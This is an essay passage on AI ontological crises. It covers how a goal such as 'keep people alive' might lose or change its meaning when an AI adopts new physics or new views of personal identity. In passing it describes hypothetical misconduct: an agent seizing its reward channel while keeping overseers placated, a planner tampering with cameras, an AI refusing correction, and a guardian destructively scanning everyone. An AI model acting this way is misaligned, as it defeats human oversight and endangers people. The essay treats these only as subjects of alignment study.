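The corridor agent's models are both written as tables. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a harder case, a diamond-making agent with unlimited computing power. Even if its designers knew the physics perfectly, they might be unable to identify diamonds in the agent's model.

The difficulty is clearest in AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's ideal agent with limits on computation. It considers every program below a certain length and running time and favours those that correctly predict its sensory input. The designers know that a program's predictions refer to bits from a webcam, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. In Arbital's most extreme example, the best predictor simulates an entire universe, finds a civilisation in it and induces that civilisation to predict the bits. To count diamonds, a utility function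 would have to locate the civilisation inside the program and decode its thoughts, which would help only if the civilisation had a concept of diamond.

Restricting the agent to hypotheses that the designers can read creates another problem. Arbital points out that an agent that gives zero probability to every universe not made of classical atoms behaves exactly like one that considers those universes possible but assigns the same utility to everything in them. An agent that learns its goal from examples can end up in the same position. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes programmers who label outcomes by how much diamond they contain and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first world model. When the system moves to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon. The system is then indifferent between all outcomes in the world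 it believes in, and the small remaining chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere determines what it does. If a guardian's tool for finding humans failed like this, the guardian would become indifferent to what happened to the people around it.

Arbital suggests some ways to find the diamonds again:

- The agent could search each new model for anything that fits a description. For carbon, this might be a thing made of six Xs close to six Ys and six Zs, with shared Xs binding it to four similar things. The designers wouldn't need to know what the model calls these parts, and the agent could repeat the search whenever the model changed. But if the Ys and Zs are protons and neutrons, the description excludes carbon-14 and settles the isotope question by accident.
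- It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This requires a model that represents causes explicitly, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with probabilistic rules for how each depends on the others over time. It also has an odd vulnerability, which Arbital credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Distant superintelligences could run many simulated copies of the agent, so that the most probable cause of its pictures would be whatever they chose.
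- Where several things fit, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, as long as it could still identify them.

A more realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using the concept of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. A goal defined in terms of wings or people might survive a radical change in the agent's theory of particles. Arbital and Soares both describe a theory of such multi-level models as important and still missing. Whether different learners would arrive at the same higher-level concepts is partly an empirical question.

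A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which makes it tempting to write a definition directly into a model of the world. The commenter argues that any realistic system would have to learn what "programmer" refers to from its perceptions. It could use the same ability to work out what a programmer is under a new physics, and its beliefs about the word would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter reports that Nick Bostrom had independently made a similar objection.

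This is convincing for carbon, and probably for programmers too. People who learned the word "carbon" from diamonds and pencils still understood it after hearing about protons. It is less convincing for storage, because a system that learned "alive" from living and dead people has seen no examples of stored people. Its learning method has to extrapolate, and different methods could fit all the examples equally well but extrapolate differently.

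### Goals defined on perceptions

Goals about sensory input don't need to be translated, but they give the agent a reason to seize control of its own input, for example by showing its webcam pictures of diamonds. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that having humans hand out the rewards wouldn't solve this problem. The humans could penalise attempts to seize the reward channel, but the agent would then have reason to keep them satisfied while it looked for a way to take control permanently.

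In the storage example, a guardian that maximised the sensor's signal would not need φ, because its goal would refer to the signal rather than to people and so would keep its meaning when the world model changed. It would rate stored people the same as dead ones, and a broken sensor stuck on "signs of life" as highly as a living population.

Better sensors would not remove the difficulty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictive model may well contain information about the tampering, even though nothing on screen reveals it. Christiano and his co-authors ask how to train the model to report such facts. This is again a problem of translation, because the information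 must be converted from the model's terms into terms people can understand.

### Goals matched to a learned model

In Hibbard's alternative, the designer supplies descriptions for the agent to match against whatever model it learns. In the first of two worked examples, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that normally cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box. It earns utility by setting one of its outputs equal to "the environment variable that is not observed".

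When Hibbard writes this instruction, the agent has no model, so the phrase has no variable to refer to. During training, the agent finds that two yes-or-no variables, which have only four configurations, cannot account for a cycle of seven. The simplest adequate model adds a third, hidden variable, and the phrase now refers to it. The agent leaves the delusion box alone because blinding itself would make it worse at guessing the hidden variable. In the second example, the agent has to predict a visible variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. It scores 0.875 on average if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

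The agent's incentive to keep observing depends on randomness in its environment. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a fully deterministic environment would no longer need to observe it once its model was accurate.

The instruction in the first example also works only because exactly one variable is hidden. Hibbard notes that a learned model might contain several. A new theory can make a definite description ambiguous by adding things that fit it. If the agent later found a second hidden variable, "the environment variable that is not observed" would fit both, even though the first variable had not changed.

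Hibbard also proves, under some standard assumptions, that an agent will not choose to modify its own utility function. However, he accepts that the match between descriptions and parts of the model may change as the agent keeps learning. When it does, what the utility function refers to can change even if its wording stays the same, and the proof does not rule this out.

### Formal work since 2011

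Four years after de Blanc's paper, Soares called it a preliminary examination of a still-open problem and restated the problem for AIXI-like agents. Scoring how well an agent has achieved a goal requires looking at the history of its environment. In Hutter's framework, that history is a program plus a record of actions and observations, but people state their goals in terms of money, flight paths or flourishing humans. Scoring the agent therefore requires a way to find these things in an arbitrary program whose physics may be unfamiliar. Soares expects the match to be convoluted and full of edge cases, because even a correct quantum model contains only approximate counterparts of atoms.

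According to *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, use bisimulation to relate a model to a simpler one that preserves its rewards and transitions. They start with a state space whose rewards are already defined and ask which distinctions the agent can safely ignore. De Blanc had to match the models without using rewards, because the new model has none until the translation is complete.

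*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result that comes closer to his problem. Suppose the rewards in two environments are weighted sums of certain outcomes. If the weights are the same and the simplified descriptions of the two environments are equivalent in their outcomes, then a simplified model built from one environment is as good as possible for use in the other. A goal can therefore move between models without loss when they describe outcomes in the same terms. The storage example doesn't meet this condition because the old model had no term for being stored, and so the goal had no weight for it.

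Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to find terms for goals that would keep their meaning whatever physical theory the agent adopts. Each of their agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and different hypotheses can describe the physical world in completely different ontologies. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. The agent can therefore have goals about computations. If a particular person's mind is a computation, the agent can check whether a universe made of atoms, quantum fields or something unknown is running it.

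This replaces the problem of finding people in a new physics with the problem of specifying which computations people are. It assumes that people are computations. The framework also requires an unusual theory of uncertainty, in which a hypothesis can leave some probabilities undefined, because with ordinary probabilities the transform implies that nearly every program is always running. It also includes a condition called the monotonicity principle, which prevents the agent from ever preferring that fewer computations run. A guardian that satisfied this principle could value people's lives, but it could never rate a world in which someone is being tortured as worse than an otherwise identical world without that person.

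## Whether to go on valuing what a new theory redescribes

An agent that can identify people in a new theory of physics must still decide whether they matter as much as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes "rescuing the utility function", a rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains that the name copies "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still reproduce the old observations. For example, the Sun appears to rise every morning whether or not the Earth goes round it. Likewise, people who valued happiness before they heard of neurons should go on valuing it afterwards.

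### The argument from warmth

In a thought experiment on Arbital, humans value warmth for its own sake. They want the outside world to be warm, and an illusion of warmth would not satisfy them, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair because they think this means that heat doesn't exist and that the feeling of it has always been an illusion, caused by particles acting on everyone's nerves. The argument against despair has five steps.

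1. Human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is a simple quality.
2. Colliding particles do not appear in that picture, so imagining them arouses no feeling of warmth. This is a fact about human imagination and gives no reason to think that particles are worthless.
3. It is also a fact that heat consists of moving particles. But people who despair because "there is really no such thing as heat" are adding a value judgement, that heat is worth having only if it is a basic ingredient of physics.
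4. Nobody had any right to expect the basic ingredients of physics to match a built-in picture. Anyone who accepts the judgement in step 3 is therefore bound to be disappointed.
5. It makes more sense to keep the value and attach it to moving particles.

People cannot rewrite their emotions, but they can make a habit of picturing warmth whenever they think of moving particles. According to Arbital, this is not self-deception, because heat is moving particles. People will still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

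The argument doesn't show that what a thing is made of never matters. A collector who learns that his Vermeer is made of twentieth-century paint may reasonably stop treasuring it. A defender of Arbital's argument could reply that the collector never owned a Vermeer, whereas the water in a hot bath really is warm. That seems right, but then the rule applies only after somebody has decided whether a discovery shows what a thing is made of or that it was never there.

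Arbital uses heat as its example because people can picture how moving particles might melt ice or warm a neighbouring object. It is even easier to see that a sock is woven thread. It is much harder to picture how neurons make up a mind, so an instruction to value certain patterns of neurons can seem arbitrary. Arbital maintains that the same argument applies however obscure the connection is. That may be right, but an agent that cannot follow the connection will also find it harder to check that it is valuing the right patterns.

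### Keeping the value and discarding it are both consistent

Arbital presents the rule as a norm that logic does not require anyone to follow. People start with muddled intuitions about warmth, which they could sort out by transferring their feelings about warmth to moving particles. They could also, in principle, erase those feelings, and would then neither value warmth nor want to value it. Both results are stable, so wanting to be consistent gives no reason to prefer either.

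The argument for rescuing a value, which means keeping it after a new theory redescribes the thing valued, is addressed to people who are still confused about whether to do so. It relies on their not wanting to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Someone who had already erased their old values would find an argument for valuing heat as baffling as an argument for valuing paperclips.

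The word "should" in the rule also needs rescuing. Many people feel that rightness must be a basic property of the universe that would move any sufficiently informed mind to act. If no such property exists, they may wonder whether anyone should do anything, including rescue their values. Arbital recommends rescuing "should" as well and accepts that this could be called circular. It argues that people who follow the circular reasoning end up with a clearer notion of "better", and that by this clearer notion it is still better not to have given up on the idea of "better".

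According to Arbital, it may be lucky that humans cannot edit their own minds. A person who comes to admire the idea of losing their old feelings still has those feelings and can be talked out of it. A guardian AI that could edit its utility function might not have this protection. If it stopped valuing human survival because its physics did not include humans as basic objects, it would have no reason to restore that value.

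### One word for two things

Suppose people used "warmth" for both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers, and valued both. They then learn from physics and chemistry that the two are unrelated phenomena. By default, they would go on valuing each as a kind of warmth. But the discovery might also lead them to reconsider whether they ever cared about chili in the same way, and the default rule doesn't tell them whether to do so.

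"Alive" could turn out to cover two things that have so far always gone together, a working body and a recoverable mind. A machine that stored people would separate the two.

### Theories built on mistakes

In Arbital's next case, people who value warmth accept an explicit theory, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and conclude that caloric is what makes warm things good. When physicists abandon the theory, these people could instead value whatever existing thing is most similar to caloric, which might be electricity. It would be more sensible to return to the feeling about warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and attach it to moving particles.

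Someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands, and then stops believing in God, has similar options. She can accept that nothing will replace God's commands and mourn the loss, look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that led her to the theory. All three are consistent. According to Arbital, most people are likely to find the third most attractive, because the feelings, unlike the theory, did not depend on a factual mistake.

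It isn't always possible to go back to an earlier intuition. An example on Arbital involves imaginary aliens who are born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands define what is right. When they begin to doubt her omniscience, they have no earlier intuition to use instead. They might decide that commands from a merely well-informed queen are valid, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible.

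It is not always desirable either. A woman, Alice, believes that property should change hands only by consent, a view she formed from ordinary experience and true information about East and West Germany. She is then troubled to learn that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. Since no factual error led her to her view, she can restate it for a world of atoms.

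Most moral theories fall somewhere between divine command and Alice's. Arbital considers three policies for a superintelligence that has to work out what someone would want with better information. It could keep the person's explicit theories unless this would stretch them enormously, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or discard them all and start from the person's intuitions. A person might not feel helped by an adviser who threw out her convictions without finding any error in them. But people are bad at constructing moral theories, and many of their theories are incoherent or cruel.

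Returning to the values that preceded a mistaken belief can mean losing values worth keeping. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal contributed to the movement against slavery. Someone who rejects the theology and discards everything that grew from it could lose the conviction that all thinking beings have rights, because people aren't born with that conviction.

The published definitions of existential catastrophe are explicit theories too. If a new physics left "expected value" undefined, a guardian following the first policy would look for the nearest quantity that still made sense. A guardian following the third policy would return to whatever makes people dread the end of humanity, so the two could protect different things.

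### Absent from fundamental physics

People who agree about the physics can still disagree about whether it explains a thing or shows that the thing doesn't exist. In *Timeless Identity*, Yudkowsky argues that no basic physical element of a person persists from one second to the next, and he therefore rejects the idea that being the same person means being made of the same atoms. In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2012) objects that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. If that were a reason to stop caring about physical continuity, it would also be a reason to stop caring about pain and happiness.

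Tyrrell McAllister replied in the comments that what matters is whether a thing reduces to physics, which it can do without being basic. Pain may reduce to something physical, while some talk of continuity makes no sense in quantum mechanics, so one could consistently keep caring about pain and stop caring about that kind of continuity. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one account of physical continuity, the persistence of particular particles, and had skipped the step of ruling out the others. Yudkowsky said that he had never stopped caring about continuity and had looked for it in causes or patterns instead.

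Dai's answer usefully corrects the rescue rule. The failure of one candidate for Y does not show that X has been eliminated, and an agent that assumed it did could discard a value too early.

### Dai's robot

Two days earlier, Dai had questioned whether people have ever carried a value into a new ontology. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, school-level physics and a little psychology for the humans and pets, and its utility function refers to these things. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of household objects as input but receives particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

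Dai thinks human values have a similar form. Everyday thinking divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such labels, yet students who learn physics can still act on their values. Dai's explanation is that they keep the old model and the old values, without translating those values into physics, and add some rules for consulting physics in particular situations. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a medical scanner and still think of the patient as someone in pain, without deciding which movements of particles constitute the pain.

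Dai considers this clever but doubts it will last. It depends on everyone having one mind with clear boundaries, and if minds could be copied or merged, people would have to say what their old categories meant.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai, who was writing on the same forum, thinks this crisis is mild at most, since a world of people and matter is just the old world without gods. A commenter pointed out that the change is far from mild for someone who derived every duty from the premise that people ought to do what God wants. Even so, that person can still use most of the old ontology to rebuild her morality. She could use much less of it if the world were redescribed in terms of quantum fields.

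Dai then suggested that the problem may have no solution. Many people dislike arbitrariness in ethics and would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. But their world model evolved piecemeal and was not shaped to fit future physics, so there may be no principled translation. In that case, nihilism might be the correct response. Dai did not endorse this conclusion, and he hoped someone would find a general method for translating values from any ontology to any other.

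One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. The only firm requirement is that the robot should still collect loose change in the kind of house it was designed for, and countless utility functions over particles would make it do that. These functions would differ on unfamiliar cases, such as a melted coin or a perfect replica.

This reply answers the claim that no translation exists, but Dai's worry about arbitrariness remains and may get worse, since somebody has to choose. A standard such as simplicity could settle the choice, but that standard would need justifying too. Asking people what they want might not help much either. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining an AI on new preference data fails when the meaning of a value has shifted, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. A guardian that asked people whether they wanted to "survive"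 could fail for the same reason.

Another reader denied that there was anything to translate. This reader argued that the world produces a mental model in a person's brain and the brain produces a value judgement from that model, so the two steps already lead from the physical world to a judgement, whatever the physics turns out to be. Dai asked what process could take any possible state of the world and return a mental model. It's a good question, because a brain models only what it can perceive or imagine. The two steps can produce a judgement about a coin on the carpet, but not about a state that nobody has learned to recognise.

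### When the transfer goes wrong

Dai's robot stops working, which is a fairly harmless failure. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 list of crises grades the alternatives by danger.

| Effect of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled and it cannot influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
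| Its utility function is scrambled and it can influence the result | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility function acquires a lot of noise | Difficult to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility function acquires some noise | Some built-in precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong considers the first case unlikely because the AI's own observations and deductions would normally have caused the crisis. He expects the AI to become inactive in the second case, where the new utility function might depend on microscopic details of a chaotic system that the AI cannot control.

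Commenters doubted this. One argued that an AI with almost no influence over what it valued would gather resources in case it found a way to gain more influence. Another suggested that a subsystem, such as the one that manages memory, might direct the AI's behaviour once its main goals no longer did. If they are right, discarding a value would be riskier than it sounds, because an AI meant to protect human survival might conclude there was no such thing and go on acting with nothing to restrain it on our behalf.

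The last two rows would include a slightly wrong rescue, such as one that attaches the value placed on people to something that resembles them in most situations.

### A case with no obvious answer

Most examples of ontological crises have a resolution that nearly everyone would accept. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Peter McCluskey describes one that doesn't. A programmer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics gives a powerful AI a simple version of the person-affecting view, on which only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer then dies, and the AI accepts corrections from nobody else. Later, people from Earth begin to settle other galaxies, and the AI models the universe with relativity.

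Newton's physics has a single present moment for the whole universe. In relativity, the present moment in a distant place depends on how the observer is moving. Two observers who pass each other at an everyday relative speed v disagree by about vd/c² about the present moment at distance d, where c is the speed of light. Earth's rotation moves machines at opposite points on the equator at about 930 metres per second relative to each other. For a galaxy 100 million light-years away in the plane of the equator, they could disagree by about 300 years.

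McCluskey lists six ways in which the AI might resolve its confusion.

| Resolution | Who matters |
|---|---|
| The AI's own frame of reference | People who exist now, by the AI's own reckoning |
| A standard frame | People who exist now, by an agreed cosmic clock |
| Past light cone | People whose births could already have sent a signal to the AI |
| Future light cone | Everyone except those whose births a signal from the AI could still reach |
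| Objective morality | Everyone, whatever their time of birth |
| The programmer's motives | Whomever the programmer would have chosen after giving up the person-affecting view |

Using the AI's own reference frame matches the original instruction most closely, but it also has the strangest results. Distant people would repeatedly start and stop mattering as the Earth turned, and two copies of the AI could disagree about whether someone mattered without disagreeing about any fact. A standard frame avoids these results, but the choice of frame looks arbitrary.

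Using the past light cone makes sense if people do not count as real until somebody could have observed them, though McCluskey doubts that this is why anyone holds the person-affecting view. Using the future light cone would include possibly astronomical numbers of distant people's descendants, whom many supporters of the view would rather leave out. Adopting either of the last two resolutions would mean abandoning the view without anyone's permission.

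McCluskey would prefer the last option if the programmer would have given up the view, but he stipulates that the programmer would reasonably have kept thinking another option served some of his goals better. McCluskey says each of the six options seems somewhat counter-intuitive, but he doesn't claim that any of them is wrong.

### How far the default goes

The rescue rule works well when a new theory clearly reduces an old concept to something else. An agent that cares about warmth and learns that warmth is the motion of particles should go on caring about warmth. It then only has to work out which motions count as warmth, which is a factual question.

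McCluskey's case is partly an elimination, because relativity has no universal present. With nothing to transfer the value to, the AI has to go back to whatever made the programmer care about the present. Arbital's test for such difficulties is to ask what people would think if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. The answer is easy for heat. But someone who grew up with relativity might settle on one of the six resolutions, or might never have been drawn to the person-affecting view at all, in which case the test replaces the programmer's value with another person's.

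An enlargement poses a different problem, because the valued thing still exists and its composition hasn't changed. Imagine 1,000 islanders who believe their island is the whole world and build a machine to protect humanity from destruction. The machine then discovers a continent with a million inhabitants. In its old world model, a volcano that killed all the islanders would have ended humanity. In the new one, the same deaths would amount to about 0.1% of all people. The machine goes on valuing people, as the rescue rule requires, but the islanders' instruction could have meant that some people should always exist, that as many as possible should live, or that these particular people should not die. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before the discovery, because such a volcano would have violated all three.

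## Survival when a person is treated as a pattern

If a machine destructively scanned everyone and a computer then ran the scans, a guardian AI would count more than eight billion deaths if it believed that people are organisms, but none if it believed that they are patterns of organisation.

### Three accounts of what a person is

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and survives only as long as that organism does. Survival requires enough continuity in how the organism is organised, but not the same atoms, which organisms replace all the time. Sauchelli distinguishes a version on which each of us is essentially a living organism, so that death ends our existence, from one on which a corpse may still be one of us. An AI guardian that used the second version might count preserved corpses as surviving people, so its designers would need to specify in its goal that the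 people must be living.

According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that lasts as long as enough of its mental life continues. Supporters disagree about which mental states count (memories, character, plans, consciousness), how much must carry over from one day to the next, and whether this requires the same brain. The pattern view is a version of this approach in which a person survives wherever the right psychological or computational organisation continues, whether in a brain, a computer or anything else.

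If machines keep a body alive after its mind has permanently gone, an animalist will say the person is still there, while supporters of the psychological approach will say the person is gone. If surgeons move the thinking part of a brain into another body, most animalists will say the person stays behind, while the psychological approach implies that the person moves. The pattern view gives the same answers as the rest of the psychological approach in both cases. Unlike stricter versions, which require a brain, it also allows the person to survive when a computer takes over from a brain that no longer exists.

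### Parfit's teleporter

Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known test of these views. A machine on Earth destroys Parfit's body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there builds a replica from new matter. The man who steps out remembers pressing the button on Earth and goes on with Parfit's life.

In a variant called the branch-line case, an improved scanner scans Parfit without destroying his body, and he can talk to his replica on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to care for his family and finish his book.

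The man on Earth and the man on Mars are two people, so they cannot both be the man who pressed the button, and the man on Earth seems to have the better claim. But the replica's memories, character and plans come from Parfit in the same way in both stories. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is "relation R" rather than identity. Relation R is the continuation of a person's psychology through overlapping memories, intentions and traits, whatever causes it to continue. On this view, dying on the branch line while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

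An order to keep people alive could therefore mean two things. A guardian concerned with identity would do everything it could for the man on Earth. One that cared only about relation R might regard his death as a small loss, roughly the loss of the few days the replica doesn't remember.

Karnofsky's *What counts as death?* describes what it is like to accept a view of this kind. He thinks of himself as constantly replaced by new people, whom he cares about much like friends because they share his personality, relationships and projects. If somebody vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. If somebody joined half of his brain to half of another person's, he would care about the result more than about a stranger but less than about himself an hour from now. He is reporting how this feels to him and doesn't claim to be certain of it. A guardian that copied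 everyone into separate, isolated computers would preserve each person's psychology but still lose many of the things Karnofsky cares about, because much of what he wants to continue lies outside his own head.

Transhumanists, who hope to enhance and lengthen human lives through technology, often rely on the idea that a person's identity consists in patterns. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that those who accept this revision of the ordinary view have to explain why anyone should want to survive as a pattern, while those who keep the ordinary view have to explain how such survival is possible.

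### Whether information can carry a person

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson grants for the sake of argument that the right program could produce a conscious person in a computer, but he denies that you could become that person. He argues that you are a material thing, which is why other people can see and touch you. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once, and uploading sends only information to the computer. Olson thinks a person can't be sent this way, just as a shoe or a dog can't be sent by telegraph.

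One way to resist this is to say that a person is literally a pattern, and so can appear in different materials. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Olson thinks that no person could be such an object, because people change and patterns don't. When somebody rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but squareness does not change. People do change, for example when they fall asleep or wake up. A person could at most be an instance of a pattern, but that isn't enough to make a person uploadable, since every stone is also an instance of a pattern and stones cannot be uploaded.

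Olson considers another reply stronger. Some philosophers hold that objects are spread out in time as well as space, so that a person is made up of stages as a railway line is made up of stretches of track. They also hold that any collection of stages makes up an object. On this view, your stages up to the scan and the computer's stages afterwards make up an object, and no matter has to travel from you to the computer. If two computers receive the scan, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two railway lines can share a stretch of track.

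Objects of this kind are easy to find. One consists of your stages until midnight and a stranger's from then on, but its survival would not comfort you if you faced execution at dawn. Something has to make a series of stages a single person. Olson suggests that later stages belong to you only if you have a selfish reason to care about them. To test this, he imagines that kidnappers scan your brain without harming it, create a computer person from the scan, and make you choose whether they torture you or the computer person. If uploading preserved what matters, you should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person, though he admits that he may be wrong about his own interests.

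A defender of the pattern view could answer that selfish concern developed in a world without copies, so it attaches to whoever will wake up in your own bed. Karnofsky says he would care about several copies in the way he already cares about his future selves. Both sides rely on the principle that whether a future person has what matters to you cannot depend on who else exists, but the principle doesn't settle which case to start from. Parfit's readers can start with the teleporter, where the replica seems to be good enough, and infer that it is also good enough on the branch line. Olson starts with the case where the original is still around and infers that the copy was never good enough.

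### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Chalmers (2014) argues for a more optimistic conclusion in *Mind Uploading*. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job, then another 1% every month. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left.

1. The man after each operation is the same man as before it, since replacing 1% of a brain does not seem enough to end a person.
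2. If A is the same man as B, and B is the same man as C, then A is the same man as C.
3. So the man at the end is the man who came in for the first operation.

Anyone who rejects the first step faces the same argument with smaller replacements, down to single neurons, and would have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person. If a person survives slow replacement, it is also hard to see why they wouldn't survive the same operations done in a day or a minute.

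Arguments made of many small steps can mislead. Minerals can replace a buried log so gradually that no single grain turns it into stone, yet it ends up as stone. Survival might likewise come in degrees and end somewhere along the way. Chalmers's defenders can answer that a petrified log no longer does what wood does, whereas the replacement circuits do everything the neurons did. That is a good answer for anyone who thinks people are defined by what their brains do, but that view is part of what is in dispute.

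The argument may also not work for sudden scanning, even if it works for slow replacement. A ship can survive a refit that replaces every plank over thirty years, but if its owners burn it and build another from the drawings, they have a new ship. Olson thinks a material thing must largely cause its own continued existence. Food and medicine can help, but they cannot be the whole cause. During slow replacement, the rest of the brain keeps running and starts using each new part, whereas in destructive scanning the machinery does everything. Olson doubts that anybody accepts gradual uploading and rejects the sudden kind, but a guardian could consistently permit gradual uploading and forbid sudden uploading.

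Professional philosophers disagree about all of this. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 of them, and 1,785 completed it. The percentages below count those who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Teleporter that uses new matter | Survival 35%, death 40%, other 25% |
| Replacement of the brain by a digital emulation | Survival 27%, death 54%, other 18% |
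| Personal identity | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15%, other 27% |

On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond all the physical and psychological facts. The psychological view has considerably more support than the view that a person would survive uploading. Fewer people answered the uploading question, so the comparison is rough, but some philosophers apparently believe that psychology makes us who we are and doubt that a computer could continue it. The survey can't show who is right, but a designer who built either answer into a guardian would be overruling many experts.

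### Which events would be extinctions

Sauchelli applies these theories to existential risk. He points out that writers on the subject want "humanity" to include descendants who have evolved into a new species, but not a dangerous AI. He therefore defines a property, H, which belongs to members of *Homo sapiens* and to any other organisms properly related to them. The relation could be descent, and it could also require that the later organisms still understand and develop our culture.

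H suits some theories of what we are better than others. Transhumanists who expect to live on as software believe they could lose H and survive. If they also define existential risk as a threat to beings with H, they must count their own successful uploading as part of an extinction. Sauchelli says they must give up either the belief or the definition. Other supporters of the psychological approach can keep something like H if the laws of nature allow minds like ours only in biological nervous systems.

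He also concludes that if continuity of memory keeps us in existence, then an event that interrupted the causes of memory in everyone at once would be an existential risk. If a virus erased all personal memories overnight but left language and practical skills intact, an animalist guardian would classify it as a terrible illness that had killed nobody. A guardian that identified people by their memories would count billions of deaths, followed by the appearance of billions of new people in the same bodies, so it would have to guard against such a virus as carefully as against a lethal one.

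An animalist can widen the theory to say that we are essentially organisms with H, which allows for evolution into new species. Sauchelli tests this with a case in which the environment suddenly collapses, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts. The operations succeed, and the patients may even return to biological bodies later. The widened animalism still implies that humanity has died out, because each organism's biological organisation has broken down. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would reject this conclusion, and he advises them to adopt a psychological theory instead.

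The theories also differ on whether an AI could be one of us. For an animalist, no non-biological AI could be, and a takeover that wiped out *Homo sapiens* would be our extinction. For a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, an AI with the right consciousness, memories and connections between mental states might be one of us, so a future containing only such AIs might not be our extinction. Sauchelli thinks that whether such a future was a catastrophe would depend largely on how it came about. If the AIs had tried and failed to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster, that would be very different from a massacre.

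This last argument conflates being you with being the same kind of being as you, and a guardian would need to separate the two. A new AI could be the same kind of being as you without being you or anyone else now alive, just as a newborn child is. Everyone alive today will probably be dead in 130 years, but nobody calls that extinction, because new people will have been born. So a theory of what keeps one person in existence doesn't determine who can carry on humanity. Designers would also need a rule for admitting new members, which functionalism alone doesn't provide.

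In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts instead from what people value about humanity, and defines it as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity would end if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, if only a couple of people survived with no hope of rebuilding, or if everyone's life became wretched. It would also end if uploads or AIs replaced human beings, however well the replacements did. Finneron-Burns says it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out.

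She bases the requirement of a human body on a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or machines write the music may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but it may matter to us. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive without a strong reason why kinship with human bodies should matter. It is fair to ask for a reason, but his preferred theories need one too, because whether anyone's memories continue matters no more from the point of view of the universe.

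The flourishing requirement would cause more trouble if a guardian used it. If a regime made every life miserable, humanity in this sense would already be gone, and a guardian told to preserve humanity would have no reason to keep the victims alive unless it was separately told to care about them.

### Five cases

The table shows what two guardians, with different theories of what people are, would count as protecting humanity.

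| Case | Animalist guardian | Pattern-view guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons slowly replace everyone's neurons | Keeps the bodies alive | Checks that the new parts do the same job |
| A machine destructively scans everyone and runs the scans | Stops the machine | Keeps the computers running |
| Everyone has many identical copies | Guards the human bodies | Guards either one copy of each person or all of them |
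| AIs take over from human beings | Prevents the takeover | Keeps existing people's patterns running, and may admit AIs as new members |
| A machine stores everyone's scan and nobody ever runs it | Prevents the scanning | Depends on what counts as the continuation of a pattern |

Both guardians could permit slow replacement of the brain if the rest of the body goes on breathing and digesting. An animalist can then regard the patient as an organism with a very large prosthesis, although animalists who think that the brain stem holds an organism together may disagree. The guardians would disagree sharply if somebody proposed to discard the bodies.

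Destructive scanning is the case where a change of theory would be most dangerous. A guardian that had just adopted the pattern view might go beyond allowing it and scan everyone as a safety measure, because software is easier than bodies to back up, move away from an asteroid and shield from disease. Under the pattern view, the guardian would still be following its original instructions.

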